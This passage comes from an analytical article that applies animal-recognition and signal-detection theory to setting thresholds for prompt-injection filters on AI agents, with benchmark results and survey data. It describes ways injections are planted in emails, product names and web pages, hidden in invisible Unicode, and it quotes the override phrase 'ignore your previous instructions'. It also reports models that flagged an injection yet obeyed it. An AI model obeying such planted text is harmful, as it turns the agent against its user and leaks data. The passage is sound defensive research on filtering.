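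Biologists call the extreme version of this policy universal acceptance. Liebert and Starks warn that an animal that does not discriminate may still be able to tell the difference. In one ant species, workers carry males into the colony to mate and show no sign of avoiding relatives. The researchers suggested that inbreeding is so unlikely in nature that accepting every male may be the best rule. Similarly, a filter that lets most injections through may still be able to distinguish them from legitimate input, since a low catch rate can come from poor separation, a sensible threshold or both.

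### How well the theory has held up

Of the 45 tests of Reeve's theory in the review by Scharf and colleagues, 79.5% agreed with the prediction, 11.4% partly agreed and 9.1% disagreed. (These percentages correspond to 35, 5 and 4 papers, or 44 in total, so the review seems to have left one out.) Most of the tests used the simplest guard model, which is also the source of the likelihood-ratio rule, so most of the evidence is relevant to an owner whose agent reads irreplaceable text.

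Four in five is a good record for a theory in behavioural ecology, but it is a count of papers, so a weak study counts as much as a strong one. Scharf and colleagues did not attempt a formal meta-analysis because the samples in each category were too small. Researchers may also be slower to publish tests that don't support the model. Over half of the experimental papers that cite the model are about insects, mostly nestmate recognition, and birds come second at 18%.

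A larger limitation is that the tests mainly show which way a threshold moves. An experiment might show that guards admit fewer strangers when robbery does more harm, as the model predicts, without showing that they admit the best number. Liebert and Starks think that calculating an exact threshold may often be impossible, because so many things affect how much harm errors do and biologists rarely know the shapes of the two curves. The reed warbler calculation is unusual because it predicts a number, but Davies says that even this prediction will be difficult to test until someone knows how the birds judge their own risk. So the animal evidence supports using the theory to decide which way to move a filter's threshold, but it gives much weaker support for where the threshold sits in the worked example.

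When an animal moves its threshold and nothing else changes, one kind of error should rise as the other falls. But when researchers moved resin, which stingless bees use in recognition, between hives, one kind of error sometimes rose without any fall in the other. The six hives differed a great deal, so chance or some unmeasured factor may be responsible. The resin may also have changed how distinct the bees' odours were, in which case the experiment altered more than the threshold.

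Sumner and Sumner, in *Signal detection*, argue that many studies cannot tell these two changes apart. Researchers often report how many intruders an animal accepts and infer that its threshold has moved, but the number also rises if the animal becomes worse at recognising intruders. Measuring both kinds of error solves the problem, provided that the bell-curve model holds. Let *Z* be the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

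*d′* = *Z*(share of harmful items rejected) − *Z*(share of harmless items rejected).

Sumner and Sumner applied this method to honeybee guards, which admit more strangers when tested away from the hive. The separation was about 2 at the hive entrance and lower away from it, where the threshold was also more permissive, so neither change alone explained the extra admissions. In Scharf and colleagues' tally, 43% of the tests involved a change in the animals' cues as well as in the threshold, which makes those tests harder to interpret as evidence for the threshold rule alone.

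The bell-curve assumption has passed at least one test in animals. Carpenter ants respond to an intruder with zero to about a dozen aggressive acts, and Sumner and Sumner treated the number of acts as a measure of how sure the ant was. Each cutoff, from one act upwards, gave a pair of error rates, and these pairs fell close to the curve that two bell curves of equal width would produce. PIGuard's results at two thresholds fit the assumption much worse. An owner should therefore apply the likelihood-ratio rule to the measured scores and treat the formula for *t* as a rough guide.

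Reeve's model, as biologists usually apply it to egg colour, predicts that hosts will reject any egg that differs enough from their own, whatever the direction of the difference. Ruiz-Raya and Soler describe several hosts that don't behave this way. Some thrushes, for instance, reject eggs that are browner than their own but tolerate eggs that differ by as much towards blue-green, so the size of the difference alone doesn't determine which eggs they reject.

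The likelihood-ratio rule can accommodate this, because it compares how common an appearance is among harmful items with how common it is among harmless ones. An egg can be unusual in a way that no parasite's egg is. Similarly, an invoice in an unfamiliar language may look nothing like a company's other records without looking any more like an injection. A filter that scores only unfamiliarity would reject it needlessly. This is an inference from birds, though computer immunology had similar trouble when its systems treated everything new as an intrusion.

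Finally, the rule assumes that the curves stay fixed while the owner chooses a threshold. Sheehan and Reeve consider this reasonable over short periods, when the mimics' appearance is already settled, but not over evolutionary time. For filters, the short period may last only until an attacker rewrites the text. A threshold calculated from last month's injections is best for those attacks, so the owner will have to recalculate it when the attacks change.

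### When the cost of an exploitation is unknown

A pair of reed warblers that raises a cuckoo loses at most one brood. An AI agent that obeys an injection might only write an unwanted poem, or it might leak every password a company holds, and its owner can rarely say in advance what the worst case is.

The rule uses the average harm from an exploitation, which can be far from the typical harm. Suppose that 99 out of 100 successful injections do about as much harm as one blocked email, and the hundredth does 10,000 times as much. The average is about 101*R*, roughly the figure in the worked example, and almost all of it comes from the one bad case. An owner who estimated *E* from a few dozen minor incidents would probably miss that case and set the threshold far too high.

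Misestimating *E* does more damage when the filter is weak. With bell curves, each tenfold increase in *E* moves the best line to the left by 2.3/*d′* standard deviations. At a separation of 1, raising *E* from 100*R* to 10,000*R* changes the best policy from accepting nearly everything to rejecting nearly everything. At a separation of 3, the same increase raises the share of injections caught from 77% to 99% and the share of harmless text rejected from 1% to 23%. These are large changes, but the filter remains useful at both ends of the range. Better separation therefore also lets the owner work with a rougher estimate of *E*.

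Uncertainty about *E* also makes the best threshold stricter. An owner who thinks that 100*R* and 10,000*R* are equally likely should use their average, 5,050*R*, which is about half the higher figure but 50 times the lower one. With a separation of 2 and one injection per thousand items, the filter would then reject about 42% of harmless text, which few users would accept. If that result seems absurd, the higher figure may never have been a serious estimate, but it may equally be that the agent should not be reading strangers' text with its current powers.

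If *E* has no upper limit, the rule gives no usable threshold. Two bell curves overlap at every score, so any threshold lets some injections through, and even a few make the expected harm unlimited. The only safe policy would be to reject everything. That might be reasonable for an agent that controls a power station, but it would amount to switching off an email assistant.

Reeve's simple guard model adds up the gains and losses from each decision, as if accepting one intruder had no effect on the value of accepting the next arrival. Scharf and colleagues list another of Reeve's models for costs that do not add up this way, such as those from usurpers and cannibals. An intruder that takes over the nest also destroys the value of every correct decision the guard would have made afterwards. An injection that gives an attacker lasting control of an agent is similar, so its cost should include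 all the useful work the agent would otherwise have done. This gives an estimate of the owner's loss, but not of the harm to other people whose data the agent can reach.

Without a reliable estimate of *E*, an owner can work backwards from the threshold already in use. For example, an owner might allow a filter to reject 1% of harmless text. If the separation is 2 and one item in a thousand is an injection, that threshold is the best choice only if an exploitation is about 70 times as bad as a false rejection. If one item in a hundred is an injection, the ratio is about 7. The owner may not know how bad a leaked inbox would be, but probably knows whether it would be worse than 70 blocked emails. If it would be, the 1% limit is too low and the filter should be stricter.

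Animals that lack the right threshold can sometimes learn it. Sherratt and O'Neill (2023), in *Signal detection models as contextual bandits*, object that signal detection theory assumes decision-makers adopt the best threshold at once, when they often have to learn it. But a discriminator learns how much damage a harmful item does mainly by accepting one, and a predator can survive a few bad meals. A filter's owner can learn how much damage false rejections do by counting complaints and failed tasks, but would have to suffer several serious exploitations to learn how damaging those are.

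It may be easier to reduce *E* than to estimate it. An injection that gets through can do less harm if the agent can draft an email but needs the user's approval to send it. With a separation of 1 and one injection per thousand items, restricting the agent so that *E* falls from 10,000*R* to 100*R* would let the owner reject 0.25% of harmless text instead of 96%, using the same filter.

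## Measuring a filter on the text its agent reads

The threshold rule needs a filter's error rates on the text that its agent reads, and published benchmark scores can be very poor predictors of those rates. In 2025, for example, the company Mozilla.ai compared nine open-source filters and concluded from a benchmark called BIPIA that PIGuard detects indirect injections effectively. Liu later tested PIGuard with thresholds that rejected 1% of harmless text. It caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, the simulated office and bank.

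### Replaying an agent's tool calls

Measuring false rejections requires text that is known to be harmless. AgentDojo includes a correct sequence of tool calls for each of its tasks, and Liu ran these calls without an attacker or a language model. The calls for 97 tasks produced 339 tool outputs, none of which could contain an injection.

Liu then planted an attack in every place where a stranger could write, such as an email body, ran the same calls again and labelled an output as injected if it differed from its clean version. Searching the outputs for the attack's wording is unreliable because AgentDojo breaks long lines in new places when it formats an output. When Liu tried a search, it labelled every output that carried one of the attacks as harmless. Three attack templates gave 432 injected outputs and 585 harmless ones.

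A second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline, and its correct tool calls produced another 1,533 harmless outputs. It has no built-in attacks, so Liu added instructions from a separate collection, InjecAgent, to product names, which marketplace sellers write. The third test, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and answers to coding questions with attacks inserted.

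An owner can do the same by recording the tool calls from tasks that went well and running them again. Real outputs may already contain injections, so someone has to check them before treating them as harmless.

### What fifteen filters caught

Liu tested fifteen filters and two general-purpose language models acting as judges. Liu gave each judge the user's request and one tool output, and asked whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. The table gives results for the judges and seven of the filters.

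| Filter or judge | Harmless AgentDojo outputs rejected at default threshold | AgentDojo tasks stopped at default threshold | AgentDojo injections caught at 1% false rejection | τ-bench injections caught at 1% | BIPIA injections caught at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
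| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen judge | not reported | not reported | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama judge | not reported | not reported | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

A filter's rank on one benchmark was a poor guide to its rank on another. Liu measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. When filters were ranked by the share of injections they caught, τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. With only fifteen filters, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

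False rejections were more consistent, with a τ of 0.67 between the agent benchmarks. But a filter's false rejection rate on ordinary prose did not predict its rate on those benchmarks. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages and 1.2% of harmless emails, but 30.1% of harmless outputs on AgentDojo and 66.9% on τ-bench.

The choice of harmless text matters even within one benchmark. PIGuard's default false rejection rate is 29.5% on all 339 clean outputs but 20% on the harmless outputs in the test with planted attacks, which are only those that no attack could reach, such as confirmations. Liu's counts imply that PIGuard flags about 42% of the outputs that strangers can write in when those outputs are clean. It flags 73% of the same outputs when they carry an injection. The bell-curve formula gives a separation of about 1.5 when the harmless examples are mostly confirmations and the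 like, but only 0.8 when they come from the same places as the injections. An owner should measure separation with harmless examples from the same places as the injections, because otherwise a filter can do well by detecting where a text came from.

The owner can choose a threshold from these error rates without drawing any curves. For each threshold, the owner multiplies the share of harmless text rejected by (1 − *p*)*R*, multiplies the share of injections missed by *pE*, and adds the two. The best threshold has the lowest total. In the earlier worked example, where one output in a thousand carries an injection and *E* is 100*R*, the total without a filter is 100*R* per thousand outputs. At the 1% setting, Horizon-Labs would reduce this to about 28*R*, while PIGuard would raise it to about 108*R*.

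All of these results assume static attacks, a fixed set that nobody revised in response to the filters. An attacker who studied a particular filter would lower its catch rate, so Liu treats the measured catch rates as upper limits. The false rejection rates do not depend on the attacker. Both benchmarks are also simulations, and real web pages and long documents are messier than their records.

The threshold for a 1% false alarm rate is uncertain. Liu chose it on the same harmless outputs used for the test, which makes every filter look better than it is. The 585 harmless AgentDojo outputs also come from three runs of the same tasks, so they appear to be 195 texts counted three times, and the threshold depends on the one or two with the highest scores. For the Llama judge, the 95% interval for the share of injections caught runs from 27% to 75%. An owner should choose the threshold on one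 set of outputs, measure the error rates on another, and collect far more than 195 harmless texts.

### Mislearned templates and single cues

Liu attributes the changes in rank to each filter's training data. PIGuard's included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. None contained the test attacks, but those attacks came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of email, table and code.

PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but only as short prompts. That training did not help on τ-bench, where these attacks sat inside product records. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of those with attacks it had not. Liu found no attack text from any of the test collections in the five public datasets that supplied Horizon-Labs with its agent-style examples, but those datasets did contain injections planted in documents and tool responses.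 Liu had enough published data to check only these two filters, so the explanation is plausible but rests on a small sample.

Hosts face a similar problem because many learn what their own eggs look like. According to Ruiz-Raya and Soler, young great reed warblers accept parasitic eggs more often than experienced females do. A bird that finds a parasite's egg in its first clutch may learn that egg as one of its own and accept similar ones in later years, an error called misimprinting. Recent experiments suggest that some hosts update their memory of their eggs each time they breed, which could let them correct this error.

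The closest equivalent of misimprinting in a filter is training on injections that someone has labelled harmless. PIGuard's problem on AgentDojo is different, because its BIPIA training examples had correct labels but were the wrong kind of text. In both cases, testing on more text from the training source would miss the problem. A misimprinted warbler accepts cuckoo eggs quite consistently, and PIGuard does very well on BIPIA. The test set therefore needs to come from the agent's own work, with labels that don't depend on how the training set was built.

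A discriminator can also rely on one cue that happens to work in the test, like the thrushes that reject browner eggs but tolerate blue-green ones. Ruiz-Raya and Soler report similar one-sided rules in great reed warblers, common redstarts and a South American mockingbird. An experimenter would conclude that thrushes are good at rejecting foreign eggs if all the test eggs were brown, but that they accept almost anything if all the eggs were blue-green.

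Prismor and Sheltron may have swapped ranks between the two agent benchmarks for a similar reason. AgentDojo's attacks use blunt phrases such as "ignore your previous instructions" and resemble the short prompts Prismor was trained on. InjecAgent's attacks inside product names don't resemble those prompts, and Prismor missed most of them. Sheltron caught 20% of AgentDojo's attacks and 95% of InjecAgent's. Nobody has shown which cues either filter uses, so the parallel with thrushes is an inference.

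BIPIA groups its attacks by goal, which shows some of these gaps. Sheltron caught 87% of the attacks that change how the agent answers the user's own question, but only 16% of those that plant actively harmful code. The Qwen judge caught 61% of those code attacks but only 1% of the attacks that change the answer, possibly because its instructions asked about unrequested actions. Attacks that request an unrelated, harmless task, like the limerick in the calendar invitation, were the hardest to catch. PIGuard caught 93% of them, but no other filter caught more than 39%. A single catch rate averages over all these goals, so an owner should test separately for the ones that would do the most harm.

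Formatting can also be a misleading cue. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs and left only the values, PIGuard's false rejections at its default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while the share of injections it caught hardly changed. This change is easy to try, but at the 1% setting PIGuard still caught only 3% of injections.

### From rejected outputs to stopped tasks

Liu counts a task as stopped if any of its outputs raises an alarm, so every additional output gives the filter another chance to stop a harmless task. If a filter rejects a share *r* of harmless outputs, and its errors are independent, it stops a task with *n* outputs with probability

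1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

At 1% per output, a task with 20 outputs has an 18% chance of being stopped.

| False rejection rate per output | Tasks stopped, 5 outputs each | Tasks stopped, 20 outputs each | Tasks stopped, 100 outputs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18% | 63% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |

AgentDojo's tasks average only 3.5 outputs and τ-bench's 2.3, so filters look less disruptive on them than they would be for an agent that works for hours. At its default threshold, Horizon-Labs rejected 0.7% of harmless outputs on τ-bench and stopped 1.6% of tasks. The same rejection rate would stop 13% of tasks with 20 independent outputs. An owner who wants to stop no more than 1% of these longer tasks needs a filter that rejects only about 0.05% of harmless outputs. Showing with 95% confidence that a filter's rate is that low would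 take around 6,000 independent harmless outputs with no false rejections.

Errors are rarely independent, however. The password confirmation that PIGuard rejects will get the same score every time it appears. Suppose a filter with a 1% false rejection rate screens 1,000 tasks of 20 outputs each and makes 200 false rejections. If the errors are independent, they stop about 182 tasks. If the filter rejects either all of a task's outputs or none of them, they stop only 10. If no task has more than one false rejection, they stop 200.

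Liu's results suggest that errors cluster somewhat within tasks. If errors were independent and every task had 3.5 outputs, PIGuard's 29.5% rate would stop about 71% of AgentDojo tasks, but it stopped 59.8%. Unequal task lengths explain part of the gap, because a long task may trigger several alarms but can be stopped only once. Prompt Guard 1, an older filter from Meta, made about 108 false rejections and stopped 52 tasks, while ProtectAI v2 made about 102 and stopped 67. An owner should therefore count stopped tasks and use that count to estimate *R*.

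When false alarms cluster, they stop fewer tasks, but retrying a stopped task does not help. For example, everyone who asks the agent to change a password hits the same false alarm. These errors are easy to find, though. If the password tool's confirmation can't contain text written by a stranger, the owner can stop screening that confirmation.

### How common injections are on the web

The base rate of injections has to come from outside the filter's test, because 42% of the outputs in Liu's AgentDojo set contain them. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other text that only discussed injections. This left 9,676 pages,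 which is fewer than half of the matching pages and about one in 124,000 of those searched.

Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound because the archive leaves out much of the content behind logins, and their search could miss injections that are disguised or in other languages. They also report that 99% of the injections they found openly try to replace the agent's task, but this is partly because they searched for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". A count made by looking for crude injections will miss the best mimics, so it cannot show how rare they are.

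Many of the injections they counted, however, would do an agent's user little harm. The most common kind tells the agent to output garbage, such as a list of random numbers. Site owners planted thousands of the injections as defences, to stop AI systems from reusing their content or to expose automated visitors. Only 13, on ten pages, were meant to extract confidential information, and nine of those targeted only the system's own instructions. Roughly half of all the injections were in response headers, technical fields that a server sends with a page. An agent that receives only the page's text would never see them.

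An owner has to measure *p* and *E* for the same kind of injection. Combining the rate for all injections with the harm from a stolen inbox would greatly exaggerate the expected loss, because hardly any of the injections counted seek to steal anything. *E* also has to include the chance that the agent obeys. Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of the injected pages to 13 models in four formats and asked for summaries. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of trials with plain text and 1.1% of trials with the page's HTML code. In six cases a model pointed out the injection but still obeyed it. If obeying an injection did 10,000*R* of harm and the agent obeyed 1% of those it read, *E* would be about 100*R*. A carefully written attack on an agent with more powers might succeed far more often than these did.

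Google scanned several editions of the same archive, using phrase matching, a language model and then human reviewers. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though most were still unsophisticated. Google gave no overall rate, and the archive lacks most social media. The increase shows that a base rate can become out of date within a few months.

### How common injections are in email

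Figures for email are harder to turn into a rate. *Microsoft: 10,000 Email Prompt Injections in Four Weeks* (Touil, 2026) reports that Microsoft's email security service, Defender, caught almost 10,000 attempted injections in that time. Calculating *p* would also require the number of emails screened. The count includes only the attempts Defender recognised, and a Microsoft notice says the protection covers organisations on certain higher-tier plans.

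Ordinary unwanted email is far more common than injections. Barracuda's *How AI and phishing-as-a-service are changing the email threat landscape* (2026) reports that one in three of the 3.1 billion emails it analysed in January 2026 was malicious or spam. An owner therefore cannot reuse a spam filter's threshold for an injection filter. If mistakes do the same harm in both cases, a filter facing one injection in a thousand emails would need a likelihood ratio about 500 times higher to reject a message than a spam filter facing one bad email in three.

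Counting injections by a single cue can also go wrong, as judging eggs by one colour can. Attackers can hide an injection by writing it in invisible Unicode characters, which a model can read but a person cannot see. Alarms from Microsoft's detection rule for these characters rose sharply from 9 February 2026 and stayed high on weekdays for about three months (Microsoft, 2026). The cause was an ordinary phishing campaign that used the characters to split words such as "funding" to get them past email filters. Anyone who counted the alarms as injections would have reported a wave of attacks on AI that did not exist.

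The opposite error is likely with a message that passes earlier checks. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an email Barracuda found that had a trusted spam score and appeared to come from the recipient's own mailbox. Its hidden text could make an AI assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

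### The base rate for a particular agent

The web-wide rate of one page in 124,000 would apply to an agent that opened pages at random, but no useful agent works that way. The injected pages in the archive came from only 285 of 24.8 million hosts, so an agent that works on one of those sites may encounter injections constantly while most other agents encounter none. Khodayari and colleagues found higher rates on job boards, shopping sites and web-hosting sites, and generally lower rates on the most popular sites.

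Attackers also try to make agents find their pages. In the Zscaler campaigns that Mascellino describes, attackers first pushed their fake sites up the search results. Suppose an agent opens five pages per search, and one search in 200 includes a poisoned result. The base rate is then one poisoned page per 1,000 opened, more than 100 times the web-wide rate, even though the attacker may have published only one page. An attacker who wants a particular company's data can also write to the company's agent directly, as often as they like. The base rate for that agent depends on how much someone wants what it can access, which web surveys don't measure.

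An owner might hope to estimate the rate from the filter's own alarms. In principle,

*p* = (share flagged − false rejection rate) / (catch rate − false rejection rate).

This works badly when injections are rare. If one output in a thousand contains an injection, a filter that catches 82% of injections and rejects 1% of harmless text will flag 1.08% of outputs. An owner who believed the false rejection rate was 0.9% would estimate a base rate of 0.22%, more than twice the true rate, and one who believed it was 1.1% would get a negative number. Someone therefore has to read the flagged texts and a random sample of the accepted ones, where the good mimics will be. If a reviewer reads 3,000 randomly chosen outputs and finds no injections, the owner can be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, provided the reviewer can recognise injections.

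An owner may not need to know the exact injection rate. If *E* is 100*R*, a filter that catches 82% of injections and falsely rejects 1% of harmless text is worth running when more than about one output in 8,200 carries an injection. The rate for random web pages is about one-fifteenth of that threshold. The 1% rate that Kale and Vishwanath consider realistic for résumés is about 80 times the threshold, so an owner screening job applications could run this filter with only a rough estimate of the rate.

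## Changing the threshold as the risk changes

An agent may spend the morning on its company's records and the afternoon on job applications from strangers, where injections may be a hundred times as common. A filter with a fixed threshold will be too strict for the records, too lenient for the applications, or both.

Suppose an agent reads 100,000 texts, 90,000 from known sources and 10,000 from strangers. One in 10,000 texts from known sources carries an injection, compared with one in 100 from strangers. The filter's separation is 3 for both groups, and *E* is 100*R*, as in the earlier worked example. The table compares the best single threshold with the best pair of thresholds.

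| Policy | Harmless texts rejected | Injections missed, out of 109 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for every text | about 1,260 | 24 | 3,700*R* |
| A stricter threshold for strangers | about 770 | 11 | 1,900*R* |

With two thresholds, the owner makes fewer errors of both kinds and roughly halves the expected loss. Moving a single threshold could not do that. The gain comes from knowing who wrote a text, which the filter's score doesn't take into account.

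Ruiz-Raya and Soler distinguish a flexible threshold from an updatable template. A host with a stricter threshold sees the same difference between two eggs but tolerates less of it. A host that updates its template has learned more about its own eggs, so the difference looks larger or smaller to it. Changing a filter's cutoff is like changing the threshold, and retraining the filter is like updating the template. A new cutoff takes effect at once and is easy to undo. Retraining takes longer, and the filter may learn the wrong thing, but it can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms.

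### Hosts that respond to risk

In *Experimental shift in hosts' acceptance threshold of inaccurate-mimic brood parasite eggs*, Hauber, Moskát and Bán (2006) painted great reed warblers' own eggs. The birds usually kept an egg with added spots if its background colour still showed. But birds that had already rejected an egg with its background completely covered then also rejected the spotted kind, within a single bout of egg-laying.

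Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event*, ran a similar test on grey bushchats, a cuckoo host in south-western China. They put a blue model egg in 18 nests, and only one pair rejected it. At 11 other nests they first added a plain white egg, waited for the birds to throw it out, and then added the blue one. Six of those 11 pairs rejected the blue egg.

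The white and blue eggs look quite different, so the birds had probably not just learned to recognise one kind of bad egg. However, the second group met the blue egg later in incubation, and Li and colleagues concede that these birds had had longer to learn what their own eggs looked like. They may therefore have had a better template rather than a stricter threshold. An owner who tightens a filter and retrains it in the same week will also struggle to tell which change helped.

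In the longest record, from Wicken Fen in England, cuckoos parasitised 24% of reed warbler nests in 1985 and 1% in 2012. For *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses to Track Three Decades of Cuckoo Decline* (2013), Thorogood and Davies put model eggs in nests there in three periods.

| Period | Obvious foreign eggs rejected | Good copies rejected | Good copies rejected after a model cuckoo appeared at the nest |
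|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–86 | 31 of 42 (74%) | 1 of 25 (4%) | 9 of 23 (39%) |
| 1997 | 32 of 126 (25%) | 6 of 39 (15%) | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| 2012 | 11 of 59 (19%) | 3 of 26 (12%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |

The warblers' rejection of obvious eggs fell by three-quarters, mostly before 1997. They also became much less likely to mob a model cuckoo. But they mobbed jays and sparrowhawks about as often as before, so they had not simply become less aggressive.

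Thorogood and Davies think the decline is more likely to come from individual birds adjusting to the risk around them than from genetic change, because pairs rejected more eggs when parasitism was common at the time they were laying. Reed warblers also settle an average of 47 km from where they hatched, so a young bird may face a different risk from its parents. But the researchers tested each pair only once a season and did not follow individual birds as the risk changed.

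The last column of the table is relevant to tightening a filter after a warning. In the 1980s, seeing a cuckoo made warblers far more likely to reject an egg that closely resembled their own. By 1997, seeing one had no detectable effect on rejection. Cuckoos look like hawks, so where cuckoos are scarce, a grey barred bird near the nest is weak evidence of a cuckoo's egg. At Wicken Fen, when cuckoos were parasitising about 5% of nests, warblers rejected more eggs only if they had both seen a cuckoo at their own nest and heard neighbours mobbing one.

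Most of these experiments used stuffed or wooden cuckoos. Štětková, in *Egg mimicry not the sight of a common cuckoo is the cue for parasitic egg rejection*, studied great reed warblers that met real cuckoos and concluded that the warblers were responding to the egg. A foreign egg in the nest is better evidence of parasitism than the sight of a cuckoo, since cuckoos sometimes visit a nest without laying. Similarly, an injection that a reviewer has confirmed gives a filter's owner better evidence of an attack than a general warning about new attacks does.

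Honeybee guards respond to changes in how much harm intruders do. A colony loses less to robbers from other hives when flowers produce plenty of nectar. In an experiment that Scharf and colleagues summarise, guards admitted more strangers and more nestmates when nectar was plentiful. Because they admitted more of both, they had probably relaxed their threshold and not just become worse at recognising strangers.

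### When a filter should be strict

The threshold rule multiplies *p* by *E*, so when injections are rare, a tenfold rise in either moves the threshold by almost the same amount. The next table applies the rule to the agent described above, assuming that exploitation does ten times as much harm when the agent is about to make a payment or delete files.

| Source and action | *p* | *E* | Injections caught | Harmless text rejected |
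|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known source, summary only | 1 in 10,000 | 100*R* | 49% | 0.1% |
| Known source, before a payment | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000*R* | 77% | 1.2% |
| Stranger, summary only | 1 in 100 | 100*R* | 93% | 6.7% |
| Stranger, before a payment | 1 in 100 | 1,000*R* | 99% | 23% |

The same email from a stranger could therefore pass when the agent is writing a summary and fail when it is paying a bill. These settings follow from the model, but nobody seems to have tested them on working agents.

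Payments raise a timing problem that birds do not have. An agent may read an email early in a task, under the lenient threshold, and much later decide to pay someone. By then the email is in its context and may have influenced the decision. The filter therefore needs to store each text's score and compare it with the stricter threshold before the payment goes through.

This comparison will often raise false alarms. If the context contains five harmless texts from strangers, and the filter has an independent 23% chance of rejecting each one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 73%. With false alarms this frequent, the owner might as well ask the user to approve every payment.

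A confirmed attack changes *p*, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. Suppose the agent's owner thinks a new correspondent has a 95% chance of being an ordinary source, which sends one injection per 10,000 messages, and a 5% chance of being a bad one, which sends one per 100. The average rate is then about 6 in 10,000. If a reviewer confirms an injection in one message, the chance that the source is bad rises to 84%, and the average rate rises fourteenfold to about 84 in 10,000. For summaries, the best filter would miss 29% of this source's injections before the discovery and only 7% afterwards, but it would then reject 6% of the source's harmless messages instead of 0.7%.

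Scharf and colleagues suggest that animals may update their thresholds in this way after each encounter, becoming stricter after a run of bad ones. A filter's owner can go further: when one agent discovers an attack, the owner can make the threshold stricter for every agent that reads the same source. The stricter threshold should not extend to unrelated sources unless the attack is a sign that they have become riskier too.

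### Parasites that punish rejection

A defender that adjusts to experience gives its opponent a reason to control that experience. In 1979 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that some brood parasites do this by destroying the nests of hosts that reject their eggs, so that the hosts accept the next egg. Biologists call this the mafia hypothesis.

Ruiz-Raya and Soler describe the most direct evidence. In experiments, great spotted cuckoos raided magpie nests after the cuckoo's egg had disappeared, and the magpies were more likely to accept a foreign egg later.

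Hoover and Robinson (2007), in *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance of parasitic eggs*, tested brown-headed cowbirds, which parasitise many North American songbirds. They used prothonotary warbler nests in boxes that other predators could not reach. The warblers' eggs were destroyed in 56% of the 46 nests where they removed the cowbird's egg and left the entrance open to cowbirds, compared with 6% of the 32 nests where they left the cowbird's egg in place. None of the 16 nests where they removed the egg and narrowed the entrance to keep cowbirds out was lost, so cowbirds probably destroyed the eggs in the open nests.

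Warblers in the punished group raised 60% fewer young than those that kept the cowbird's egg. Retaliation makes rejection harmful too, and here it made *E* in the threshold rule negative, so a warbler did better to keep the egg however obvious it was. But the experiment does not show that warblers learn this, because prothonotary warblers accept cowbird eggs anyway and the researchers removed the eggs themselves. Ruiz-Raya and Soler overstate the result when they cite it as a case of hosts rejecting less after punishment.

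Other searches for retaliation have failed. Researchers found none in great spotted cuckoos in Israel or common cuckoos in Japan, according to the National Wildlife Federation's *Bullies of the Bird World*. Turner, Hauber and Reichard (2022), in *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis*, found that dark-eyed junco nests in Virginia did better when researchers had removed the cowbird's egg (116 nests) than when they had left it (46 nests), the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Nobody designed those removals as an experiment. The juncos also had little to gain by giving in, since only 5 of the 46 nests that kept a cowbird's egg produced any young juncos.

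Cowbirds may also destroy nests for another reason, which biologists call farming. A cowbird that finds a nest too late to lay in it can destroy it, so that the owners build another and she can lay in that one. Hoover and Robinson saw signs of this too. Nests without a cowbird's egg were destroyed 20% of the time if cowbirds could enter them, and cowbirds parasitised 85% of the replacement nests that the researchers could check.

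Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen (2016) modelled both behaviours in *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance of avian brood parasites*. They found that farming alone gives hosts no reason to accept eggs, but retaliation does if the parasite returns to the same host. Acceptance then rises and falls in a cycle. While retaliators are rare, a host does best to reject the first egg and accept later ones only if punished. Such hosts make retaliation worthwhile, so retaliators spread. Once they are common, hosts do better to accept at once and avoid losing a clutch. Retaliation then brings the parasites no extra benefit, so it declines.

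The hosts' flexibility makes this possible. In an earlier model by the same three researchers, *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* (2014), retaliation emerges when hosts can change their behaviour. A retaliator gains nothing from a host that always rejects, so holding out would benefit other hosts. But in the 2016 model, a host that holds out never does better itself than one that yields after punishment.

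A company that runs thousands of agents is in a different position, because the benefit of holding out goes to the company itself. If it never loosens a filter in response to threats or disruption, attackers have less reason to try them. To retaliate, an attacker would also need to notice the rejection and have some other way to do damage, such as flooding the company's inbox. This is all inferred from the birds and the models, and retaliation seems less likely to trouble a filter's owner than quieter manipulation.

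### How attackers could move a filter's threshold

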